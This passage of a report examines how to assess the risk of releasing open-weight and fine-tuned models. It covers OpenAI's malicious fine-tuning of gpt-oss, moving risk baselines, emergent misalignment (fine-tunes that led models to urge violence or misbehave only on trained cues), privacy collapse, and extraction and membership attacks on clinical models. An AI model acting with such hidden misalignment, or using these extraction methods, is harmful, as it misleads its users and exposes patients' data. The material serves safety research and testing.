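The evidence that gpt-oss added little compared with other open models is weaker than OpenAI's summary suggests. The introduction to the model card says that an existing open model came close to the *fine-tuned* gpt-oss on most tests. The study and a later part of the card make only the weaker claim that an existing model came close to gpt-oss *as released*. But an attacker would use the fine-tuned version, which was generally the most capable open model that Wallace and colleagues tested.

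But OpenAI did not fine-tune the other models in the comparison, and in its own biology tests it gave a browser to gpt-oss but not to them. An attacker with millions of dollars to spend could have fine-tuned Kimi K2 instead. The measured gap therefore probably overstates what gpt-oss added, though nobody knows by how much.

A more skilful attacker might also have got more capability out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small, their supporting software was simple, and some scores were uncertain by several percentage points.

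METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted about half of them, including five of the six that METR considered most urgent. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them.

The argument depends on o3 being below the High level. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. One outside recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would leave a major gap. Because the thresholds are unpublished, outsiders cannot tell how close either model came to them.

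METR's review was also limited. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

METR notes in a footnote to its review that OpenAI's threat model left out cases where a better-resourced organisation makes gpt-oss more dangerous, even by accident, and then publishes the result. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and releases the new weights. OpenAI's study therefore doesn't show that such a release would be safe.

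### When inference is enough

RegLab inferred that there was no added risk, whereas OpenAI measured what fine-tuning could add, and then acted as though a derivative of a public model could still add risk. It published gpt-oss but kept the weights of the maliciously fine-tuned versions private and described their training only in outline. Few potential attackers could do that training themselves, and publishing the weights would have given all of them the results.

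The results also show that the effects of fine-tuning are hard to predict. OpenAI used the same starting model and general approach for biology and hacking, but the biology scores rose substantially while the hacking scores hardly moved.

Developers can infer the added risk rather than measure it when the new skill has no plausible route to serious harm, the training data are harmless, and the people who might misuse the model could do similar fine-tuning themselves at little cost. The covenant detector meets these conditions fairly well, and testing whether it helps with biological weapons would waste RegLab's time. A small check is still worthwhile, because narrow fine-tuning can change a model's general behaviour in unintended ways. The team could ask the base model and the fine-tuned one the same few hundred questions, including some harmful requests, and compare the answers.

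Developers need to measure what fine-tuning adds when it teaches a skill that could contribute to serious harm, removes refusals, or uses data or computing power that most people can't get. Suppose a biotechnology company fine-tunes an open model on its private laboratory notebooks so that it can troubleshoot experiments with viruses. Before publishing the weights, the company should test its model against the base model and the best open models available. It should first remove refusals from all of them, because otherwise it might mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

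OpenAI's study would be somewhat reassuring if this company's base model were gpt-oss, because a well-funded effort failed to bring that model up to the High level. But OpenAI did not have the company's notebooks, and its result would not be evidence about a different base model.

### A baseline that moves

Choosing which models to compare against is a difficult part of any such measurement. OpenAI initially compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which the fine-tuned version generally beat. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the assessment, which reduced the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that they were so capable that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art.

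Suppose a test scores how much a model helps a novice with some dangerous task, from 0 to 100. The best public model scores 30, and experts expect serious harm once a public model reaches 60. Every developer publishes a model only if it scores at most five points above the best public one.

| Release | Score | Rise over the previous release | Rise over the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | – | – |
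| 1 | 34 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 38 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 43 | 5 | 13 |
| 4 | 47 | 4 | 17 |
| 5 | 52 | 5 | 22 |
| 6 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| 7 | 61 | 5 | 31 |

All seven releases pass, but together they more than double the score and push it past the danger line. If each release is allowed to score up to d points higher than the last, n releases can raise the score by n × d points. Imprecise tests make this worse, because with a five-point margin of error, every developer in the table can truthfully report that its model was not measurably more dangerous than the one before.

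In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) call it "a slippery slope" to judge each open release against the previous one. They accept that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but warn that relying on that comparison alone could let total risk grow exponentially. Wallace and colleagues agree that developers should also consider absolute risk.

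But there is a good argument for the moving baseline. The developer of release 7 can't withdraw release 6. If the developer withholds release 7, the public still has release 6, which scores 56, so the decision affects only the last five points. Comparing release 7 with the starting point would blame the developer for 26 points of risk that would exist anyway.

Both comparisons are correct. Comparing with the latest baseline measures what one developer's decision changes, and comparing with an older one measures what the rule all developers follow has allowed.

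One remedy is to fix a reference date and limit the total rise since then. In the example, developers could agree to compare every model with the starting score of 30 and allow a rise of 20 points. Release 5, which scores 52, would be the first to fail. This is the same as setting an absolute ceiling of 50, so someone has to choose the ceiling and justify it. The ceiling also has to be public, or outsiders will have the same difficulty that METR had with OpenAI's thresholds.

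Another objection is that a cumulative limit disadvantages latecomers. The developer of release 5 adds no more than the developer of release 3 did, but the earlier releases have used up nearly all the allowance. The limit also works only if most capable developers respect it. If one of them publishes a model that scores 58, holding everyone else to 50 protects very little.

Better defences could also justify raising the ceiling by making a given capability less dangerous. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the benefits of open weights might outweigh even a large number of deaths at one level of capability, but that releases would do net harm at higher levels. The right ceiling therefore also depends on the benefits of release, which a comparison of capability scores leaves out.

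The best approach is to use both tests. A developer near the frontier should measure what its release adds to the models already available, and should also refuse to release a model that exceeds a published ceiling, even if the increase that takes it over is small. It should be wary of counting closed models in the baseline because, as Raman and colleagues note, a company can withdraw them quickly. A small team whose model is far below the ceiling can usually consider only the marginal risk.

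### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

On 15 July 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model that handles text, images and audio. It has 975 billion weights, eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines, 2026) explains that the company mainly asked whether the release would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

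Thinking Machines' staff tested Inkling for dangerous capabilities and everyday misuse, and four outside organisations examined the model before release. FAR.AI, for example, tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned the model to estimate its worst-case capabilities, much as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

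Because a model can add risk without being more capable than its rivals, the company also considered whether Inkling's range of inputs, ease of customisation or accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. This improved on the approach of OpenAI, which had relied on test scores and listed ease of fine-tuning among the factors it left out.

The conclusion is plausible, since several open models already scored higher than Inkling on general tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Inkling scored 29.7%, compared with 40.1% for GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. But Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives no scores for biological or hacking capabilities. Its safety scores measure how the released model responds to harmful and harmless prompts, and fine-tuning can change those responses.

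Inkling-Small, released two weeks later, shows why accessibility matters. It has 276 billion weights but scored 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, compared with 77.6% for Inkling. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), a compressed version needs at least 180 gigabytes of graphics memory. Inkling needs at least 600. A baseline that recorded only the best public score would barely change after this release, even though the release put similar abilities within reach of many more people.

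Each release can also help developers train later models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open models in the final phase of Inkling's training. A developer who assesses only what people can do directly with a new model will miss this contribution.

Thinking Machines does not claim to have solved the problem of measuring worst-case and marginal risk. In August 2026, its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* listed both among the research questions the company wanted to fund.

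### The November 2026 framework

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 would make both kinds of analysis standard before a frontier open-weight release. Developers would attack their own models, including by fine-tuning them, and compare them with existing tools and closed models. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a leading developer of open models.

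Under the framework, whether a release is too risky depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after fine-tuning, and how well society can withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues argue that the capability threshold should be lower for an open model than for a closed one, because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw open weights.

A model then falls into one of three zones. Developers can publish a green-zone model in full only if the risk would remain acceptable after someone stripped its safeguards or maliciously fine-tuned it. A yellow-zone model needs a restricted or staged release. If a model crosses a "red line" in an area such as biological or cyber risk, developers suspend its release.

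The framework's advice on the drifting baseline is that developers should periodically review whether cumulative trends have shifted the appropriate threshold. This recognises the problem but gives no schedule or numerical limit, and it leaves the review to the developers. In the invented series, a careful developer might stop at release 5 and a less careful one might continue to release 7, and both could say they had followed the advice.

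The framework also has a moving baseline, because it recommends the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones and lighter measures for those well below them. As closed models improve, an open model with the same dangerous abilities could qualify for lighter testing. The red lines should prevent the worst outcomes if the lighter testing can still detect when a model has crossed one.

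Smaller teams would also benefit from the framework's recommendation to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data or method, instead of relying on an earlier assessment.

### Open models since gpt-oss

The open models available in 2026 are much stronger than those OpenAI used as its baseline.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Best open model, July 2026 | Best closed model, July 2026 |
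|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 80.1% | 91.1% (Kimi K2.6) | 94.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.6 Sol) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 62.4% | 80.6% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 95.0% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 14.9% | 40.1% (GLM 5.2) | 53.3% (Claude Fable 5) |

The figures come from the gpt-oss and Inkling model cards, and the 2026 columns show the best of the models in Inkling's comparison. The test conditions were not identical, and the tests measure general ability, not danger. The figures still show that a comparison with Kimi K2 or DeepSeek R1 is out of date.

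OpenAI's findings on hacking are the least likely to hold for newer models. gpt-oss failed largely because it was poor at long tasks and tool use, and open models have since become much better at both. GLM 5.2 scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, close to Claude Fable 5's 84.6%. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance. Thinking Machines cites this as a reason not to release weights indiscriminately.

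These advances strengthen the argument from openness for a team that fine-tunes a small, older model, because someone looking for help with a crime can use much better public models than a version of Mistral 7B trained on property deeds.

The argument is weaker for a team that fine-tunes one of the strongest open models. Such a model can do more harm once its refusals are gone, and Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the difference in dangerous capability between a model with safeguards and one without grows with the model's size. A team that removed refusals from GLM 5.2, even as a side effect of other training, could not rely on the gpt-oss results or on GLM 5.2 already being public, and would have to test its own model.

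## Narrow fine-tunes that changed a model's general behaviour

Since 2025, several research groups have found that training a model on a narrow task can change much more than how it does that task. Some models trained to write faulty code began to recommend violence, and some trained on ordinary customer-service conversations became careless with private information. The argument that a fine-tuned model is no more dangerous than its open base assumes that narrow training changes little beyond that task.

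### Insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming. Every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw that the user had not asked for. In reply to questions unrelated to code, the resulting model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity.

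Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a rise in misaligned behaviour, such as deception or dangerous advice, that fine-tuning causes outside the subject of the training data and that does not come from a loss of ability. This definition excludes a model that gives bad medical advice after training on bad medical advice, because it has only learned its task.

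In the original experiment, control models trained on secure answers to programming requests did not become misaligned. Neither did those trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes, at least on the standard questions. This suggested that giving people flawed code without telling them contributed to the misalignment.

How often the model misbehaved depended heavily on the questions. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the well-known 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

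### Which models and which data

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to other subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write both correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any of the fields made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct ones did not. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice was asked for ten ways to get money quickly and listed robbing a bank first, whereas the original GPT-4o started with freelance work.

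In these tests, mild misalignment appeared only once the share of bad training answers reached 75% for insecure code and 25% for incorrect health advice.

Results for open models vary more.

| Model | Narrow training data | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% (eight selected questions), 6% (48 chosen in advance) |
| Qwen3-32B | Insecure code | 0% |
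| Qwen3-32B | Bad medical advice | about 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | Bad medical advice | 0–9% |
| An open model with 14 billion weights | Bad advice | up to 40% |

Schreiber and Goldstein report the first four results, and Wang and colleagues report the last, mostly from other teams' work. The teams used different questions and graders, so small differences between rows mean little. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports similar misalignment rates of 27% to 35% for three models narrowly trained on medicine, finance and sports. By contrast, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models that found misalignment in well under 1% of answers.

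Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest test of fine-tuning on insecure code. They trained two copies of each of 12 open models, one on insecure code and one on secure code. Both copies then completed 240 unfinished sentences, and the completions were scored from 0 to 10. They did this twice with different random seeds. Only two models did significantly worse both times after insecure training. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion weights, scored 3.7 points lower on average, and Qwen3-235B scored 1.1 points lower. Three more models did worse in one of the two runs. GPT-4o, which they also tested, fell by 2.4 points, while gpt-oss-120b showed no significant change.

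They concluded that the effect grows with model size and appears reliably only above about 200 billion weights. This would be reassuring for a team using Mistral 7B, but later work contradicts it. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 misaligned datasets and tested each with 3,202 prompts covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. If r is the share of answers that show a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the share afterwards, their score is

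(r′ − r) / (1 − r),

which is the rise as a fraction of the largest rise possible. A model that went from 50% to 70% would score 0.4.

Average scores showed no clear relationship with model size. Ministral-3-14B, a small model from the company that made RegLab's base model, had the worst score, 0.565. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.306 and Gemma-4-31B scored 0.079. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so part of its score may reflect lost competence.

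The choice of training data probably explains much of the disagreement. Training on insecure code has its clearest effects in very large models, while training on bad advice also affects small ones. In the tests by Domingues and colleagues, models trained on insecure code gave essentially no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, though they did become somewhat more discriminatory. A team therefore can't assume that a small model is safe because of its size or because it passes a short test.

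### Proposed explanations

According to Wang and colleagues, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on, including villains and people who give bad advice as a joke. When a fine-tuner rewards wrong answers, strengthening one of these characters is an easy way to make wrong answers more likely. The character's other habits then appear in unrelated conversations.

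To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns. Of 2.1 million patterns in GPT-4o, the one with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single pattern produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

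This is good evidence that such patterns help to cause the behaviour, but it doesn't let us predict which datasets will activate them. Schreiber and Goldstein emphasise the length of training. In their code experiments, models had learned 93% of the task, on average, before misalignment appeared. The two accounts are compatible, since a model could learn the task first and take on the character later. In the medical experiments, however, misalignment appeared early, and stopping training soon enough to prevent it would have left much of the task unlearned.

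A model doesn't seem to need safety training for a narrow fine-tune to change its general behaviour. Wang and colleagues found the effect in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Mistral 7B's lack of safeguards therefore doesn't rule out that fine-tuning made its general behaviour worse.

### Privacy collapse

These experiments used deliberately incorrect training data. Most fine-tuners try to use correct data, which did little damage in the controls but can still weaken a model's refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews several examples, including a Llama 2 chat model that became less safe after training on school mathematics. *DataShield* (2026) found that models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after ordinary fine-tuning, but had a stronger tendency to comply.

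*Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, January 2026) reported a similar problem with personal information. The paper studied contextual privacy, the ability to judge whether sharing something is appropriate in a given situation. For example, if a bank manager asks an AI assistant to send his son some insights on savings for a school project, and the assistant finds a customer's balance in the manager's notes, it should leave the balance out.

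In one test, PrivacyLens, the model reads 493 scenarios like this one and answers yes or no to whether including the information is acceptable. In the other, CIMemories, the model has a long personal profile of a user and writes a message for them, such as a request to change projects at work. A second model then checks whether the message reveals anything inappropriate.

In the main experiment, Goel and colleagues generated 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two answers. In the "control" answer, the assistant used only the information it had been given, or asked before looking elsewhere. In the "helpful" answer, it used whatever it could reach. For example, when a user asked about their last appointment, the helpful assistant added that they had been discussing back pain and that it had found some articles. Goel and colleagues then fine-tuned six models on each set of answers.

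| Model | PrivacyLens score before | After "helpful" training | After control training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1% | 5.6% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.5% | 50.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.3% | 11.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.2% | 1.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.5% | 39.6% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B (open weights) | 72.4% | 24.6% | 62.0% |

On average, helpful training cost the models about 70% of their original PrivacyLens score and 15% of their CIMemories score.

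Training on some existing datasets also lowered PrivacyLens scores. Conversations about emotional experiences lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 24% and GPT-4.1 mini's by 20%. The drops were 17% and 19% for customer-support conversations, and 20% and 19% for code that printed its internal variables for debugging. School mathematics made almost no difference. The models trained on emotional and customer-support conversations did about as well as before on common-sense questions, and their results on a test of harmful tasks changed by at most 2%, so a developer running only those tests would have missed the problem.

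Goel and colleagues found the largest effects with data that was less ordinary than their study's title implies. They describe the helpful answers as containing no explicit privacy violations, but their instructions for generating those answers asked for replies that cross privacy boundaries while seeming helpful. The effects were much smaller with existing conversations, though those results are more relevant to most fine-tuners.

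The controls also make the results harder to interpret. Goel and colleagues put the loss from control training below 1.5%, but the full results show relative losses of 14% to 17% for three of the six models. GPT-4.1 mini lost 14% of its score after control training, not far below the 19% to 20% it lost after training on real conversations. The evidence is stronger for GPT-4o mini, which lost only 2% after control training.

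Another weakness of PrivacyLens as a measure of what changed is that the right answer is always to withhold the information. A model that had only become more inclined to answer "yes" would therefore appear to have become worse at judging privacy. GPT-4o mini's score of 1.6% means it approved of sharing in nearly every case. Because the models had to write messages in CIMemories, those results suggest that the decline in privacy judgement is real, though they also suggest it is smaller than the PrivacyLens scores imply.

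Most of the evidence comes from closed OpenAI models. Llama 3 8B was the only open-weight model, and it went through its training data ten times, compared with once for the others. The study shows that fine-tuning on useful, well-meant data can make a model worse at protecting personal information, but it gives no reliable estimate of how often this happens in open-weight models.

Goel and colleagues scored each emotional conversation in the training data by how far it pushed the model away from privacy-protecting behaviour. Removing the worst 10% reduced GPT-4o mini's loss from 24% to 15%.

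### Misuse and accident

When the base model is open, publishing a fine-tuned version gives little to someone who intends harm if they could easily have made the same model themselves. But being able to make the model does not protect people from accidental harm. They download it because they trust its publisher, and don't know that it behaves worse than the base model they would otherwise have used.

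Suppose a base model gives dangerous advice in one answer out of 1,000, and a fine-tuned version does so in five out of 1,000. If users ask the fine-tuned version 200,000 questions instead of asking the base model, they receive about 1,000 dangerous answers rather than 200, so the release has added about 800 even though the base model is still available to everyone.

The accident risk of a fine-tuned model is best compared with that of whatever people would have used instead, which isn't always the base model. A county office might use the fine-tuned model to replace a keyword search, which can't give anyone advice. A company might use it to replace a newer chatbot with better safeguards than either the base model or the fine-tuned one.

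In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) argued that cheaper fine-tuning would help some malicious people, and that it could also produce more models with dangerous abilities or misaligned behaviour than anyone could properly evaluate. Later experiments on emergent misalignment make the second concern more concrete.

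Releasing a fine-tuned model may add misuse risk even when the base model is already open. In 2023, a team fine-tuned an open chat model to stop refusing requests and withheld the fine-tuned weights.

### When the new data are the hazard

Fine-tuning can also add a dangerous ability that the base model lacked. Evo 2, released by the Arc Institute and its partners in 2025, is an open model that works with DNA sequences. As a precaution, its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants.

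Evo 2's developers excluded some data to try to keep an ability out of the public model. If another team fine-tuned Evo 2 on that kind of data and published the result, the fact that Evo 2 was already public would not justify the release. Even if the data were public too, collecting them and training the model well would take expertise that many people lack, and publication would spare them the effort.

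The hazard may also spread to other models. Chan and colleagues note that developers can combine separately fine-tuned versions of the same base model into one that is more capable than any of them. A team with hazardous data should therefore assess it before training and consider leaving out the riskiest part, as Evo 2's developers did.

### What this means for a model that only reads deeds

RegLab's detector is unlikely to show emergent misalignment, because it was trained on correct answers and models trained on correct answers did well in the controls. The closest direct evidence is *Do as I do (Safely)*, in which Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on seven standard datasets, including one of 9,427 true-or-false questions. With the usual prompts, none of the resulting models complied with any request in a set of harmful instructions. In earlier work, the same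 model had complied with 12% to 16% of them after training on general instructions and replies.

That result is encouraging but not conclusive. One of the seven datasets, a set of school mathematics problems, had weakened a Llama 2 chat model in another study. Unlike Mistral 7B, Llama 2 Chat had extensive training to refuse.

Most of the detector's training pages contain a covenant, and for those pages the model learns to copy out the racist clause. These are accurate quotations in answer to a legitimate question, unlike the harmful advice in the experiments. Training a model to write thousands of such clauses could still make it slightly more prone to discriminatory statements elsewhere. RegLab has not published a test of this.

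How a county uses the model matters more than any of this. In Santa Clara County, the detector receives only the text of deeds and has no access to email or personal profiles, so the failures in *Privacy Collapse* could hardly occur. If its general behaviour had worsened, county staff would probably never encounter the change, because they don't ask the model for advice.

This protection comes from the surrounding software and is not included with the weights. RegLab published a complete language model, which anyone can chat with, build into an assistant or fine-tune again. RegLab can't know that everyone will use it only for deeds, which is a good reason to test its general behaviour even though the risk is low.

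### Cheap tests before and after fine-tuning

Running the same questions through the base and fine-tuned models, with the same settings, takes little computing. RegLab's model processed more than 600 pages of deeds a minute, so 1,000 short questions would take only a few minutes. Most of the work is choosing the questions and checking the answers.

| Test | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Open-ended questions about unrelated subjects | Emergent misalignment |
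| Harmful requests | Weaker refusals |
| Questions about racial and religious groups | Bias picked up from the covenants |
| Yes-or-no privacy questions, with "yes" correct in half | Carelessness with personal information |
| General knowledge and following instructions | Lost ability that could look like misbehaviour |

The balance in the privacy test matters especially for the detector. Most of its training pages had "yes" as the right answer, so it might lean towards "yes" on any question. It would then do badly on PrivacyLens without having learned anything about privacy.

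The number of answers determines how small a change the test can detect. Suppose 2% of the base model's answers are harmful and 6% of the fine-tuned model's are. With 100 answers from each model, the difference of four percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 5.4 points, so it could be due to chance. With 500 from each, the margin is about 2.4 points, and the releaser can be fairly confident that the model has become worse. These margins assume that each answer is to a separate question, since ten answers to one question provide less information than one answer to each of ten questions.

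Standard questions can also miss behaviour that appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt told it to put its answer in a code template. GPT-4.1 trained on the "educational" control data from the original experiment also became misaligned when prompts included cues from its training.

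Such hidden behaviour also makes it harder to tell whether a repair has worked. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misalignment in GPT-4o by training it on 120 examples of secure code. But Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on up to 10,000 harmless conversations and found that the models could pass the standard test and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original code data.

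RegLab could check for this by repeating some of the questions in its training format, for example by placing a harmful request where the text of the deed normally goes. A model that behaves well in ordinary conversation but badly in that format would need more work before release.

If a test shows a decline, an earlier copy of the model may be better. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies during training and found that, in five of the seven runs where insecure code caused misalignment, an earlier copy had learned at least 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. Saving copies takes few resources, especially with LoRA. If no earlier copy is good enough, the releaser can change the training data or publish the before-and-after results on the model card, with a warning to use the model only for deeds.

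## Clinical language models: what released weights can reveal about training records

Few researchers have the computing power and access to records needed to train a language model on hospital notes, so those who train one often want to share it. The worry is that the weights themselves hold information about patients that someone could extract. This differs from privacy collapse, which concerns information a model is given in use.

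### Searching BERT for diagnoses

*Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) reported an early test of this. BERT is a language model trained to predict hidden words in a text from the words on either side.

Lehman and colleagues trained BERT further on notes from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care records. The database's publishers had already removed the patients' names, so the team inserted random names from US government lists, which let them attack the model without exposing anyone. Their tests covered 27,906 patients whose names appeared at least once in 1.2 million notes.

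In the first test, they gave the model a sentence such as "Mr. John Doe is a patient with" followed by a blank, and ranked possible conditions by how well each fitted. They scored the rankings by AUC, the chance that a condition the patient has ranks above one the patient doesn't have. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Ranking method | AUC |
|---|---|
| BERT trained on the notes | 0.53 |
| A larger BERT trained on the notes | 0.67 |
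| BERT trained only on sentences pairing each name with each of that patient's conditions | 0.78 |
| How common each condition is, ignoring the name | 0.93 |

An attacker would have done better to ignore the model and guess common conditions. This was true even for the third model, whose training text contained only names and diagnoses. For conditions affecting fewer than 50 patients, its AUC was 0.57, compared with 0.79 for guessing by frequency.

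The team then trained a second program to predict diagnoses from BERT's internal representation of a name and a condition. It did slightly better when they left the name out, so it had mostly learned which conditions were common. They also tried to tell from the model whether a name had appeared in the notes. The AUC was 0.51, about the same as for an ordinary BERT that had never seen the notes.

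In the last test, which was less reassuring, Lehman and colleagues generated 500,000 passages from each model and looked for names to which the trained model assigned a much higher probability than ordinary BERT did. Of the top 100 names, 84 belonged to real entries in the data when the model was trained on notes with the patient's name inserted into every sentence, and 16 did when it was trained on the notes as written. When a passage from the model trained on the notes as written mentioned both a patient and a condition, the patient had the condition 23.5% of the time, compared with 12.2% for ordinary BERT. The team considered this inconclusive because the model might only have learned which conditions are common in intensive care.

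Lehman and colleagues could not reliably recover sensitive information, but they still advised researchers to release only models trained on fully de-identified notes. That advice was sensible because their attacks were simple, only 0.3% of sentences in the notes mentioned a patient's last name, and BERT is not built to write text. They warned that larger models, and models that generate text one token at a time, might leak more.

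### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A model has memorised a passage when it retains that specific text, rather than the general style and content of the records. Two kinds of attack exploit memorisation.

Extraction means getting the text out. To test for it, an evaluator takes a training record, cuts it in two, gives the model the first part (the prefix) and checks whether the model continues with the second. In the version that Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, use for names, a name s is extractable from a prefix c if

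s = argmax P(s′ | c),

where s′ ranges over all strings of the same length. In other words, the right name must be the model's most likely continuation. A real attacker needs a prefix too, but might have an anonymised copy of the note or be able to guess its standard opening.

Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record, or most of it, and can compare how probable the text is under the two models:

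score(x) = log P(x | fine-tuned model) − log P(x | base model).

Suppose fine-tuning raises the log-probability of a typical unseen note by about 10, because the model has learned how the hospital's doctors write. If one note's log-probability rises by 30, that note was probably in the training data. The public base model helps the attacker measure these changes because it is an exact copy of the model before fine-tuning. Mistral's openness is therefore a slight disadvantage for privacy, although RegLab offered it as a reason not to worry about misuse.

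Just knowing that someone's record was in the training data can reveal sensitive information. If a hospital announces that it trained a model on notes from its HIV clinic, anyone who can show that a neighbour's record was included has learned the neighbour's diagnosis.

A good average result on a membership test can also be misleading. Suppose a model can recite ten of its 10,000 training notes in full and treats the rest like notes it has never seen. An attacker guessing membership would be right about 50.05% of the time, which is close to chance, even though ten patients would have no protection. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of leakage concentrated in individual records and recommends testing membership and extraction on the same sensitive examples.

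### Medical models since 2025

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models with eight billion weights to suggest diagnoses. They used 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System and left the identifying details in. They then gave each model the beginning of a training record and counted how often its continuation reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original.

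| Model | Length of prefix | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct | 50 tokens | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 500 tokens | 7.2% | 28.2% |
| Med-Llama-3 | 50 tokens | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| Med-Llama-3 | 500 tokens | 8.8% | 30.5% |

The paper's headline range of 2% to 30% overstates the effect of fine-tuning. With long prefixes, models not fine-tuned on these records matched 7% to 9% of them, presumably because hospital notes contain a lot of standard wording. Fine-tuning still added about 21 percentage points, which is a large increase.

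Across 10,000 outputs, the fine-tuned Llama model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information, the identifying details that US health privacy law covers. These were 2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The count is for the fine-tuned model only. An untuned model might have produced some of the correct ages from context, though it would have been much less likely to produce the correct names.

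Li and colleagues also read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original notes. They found 30 identifying details that their detection software had missed, and 98 other sensitive details, such as histories of substance use and family trauma. This weakens the usual advice to de-identify records before training, because software misses some identifiers and a rare combination of diagnosis, treatment and family history may identify someone even without a name.

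Memorisation rose with longer prefixes, larger models and more passes through the training data. The randomness setting during text generation made little difference. Memorisation had grown substantially by the third or fourth pass, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. Stopping after the seventh pass rather than the tenth kept one measure of memorisation at 7.5% instead of 11.6%. A team that selects a version by accuracy alone will therefore avoid some memorisation, but far from all of it.

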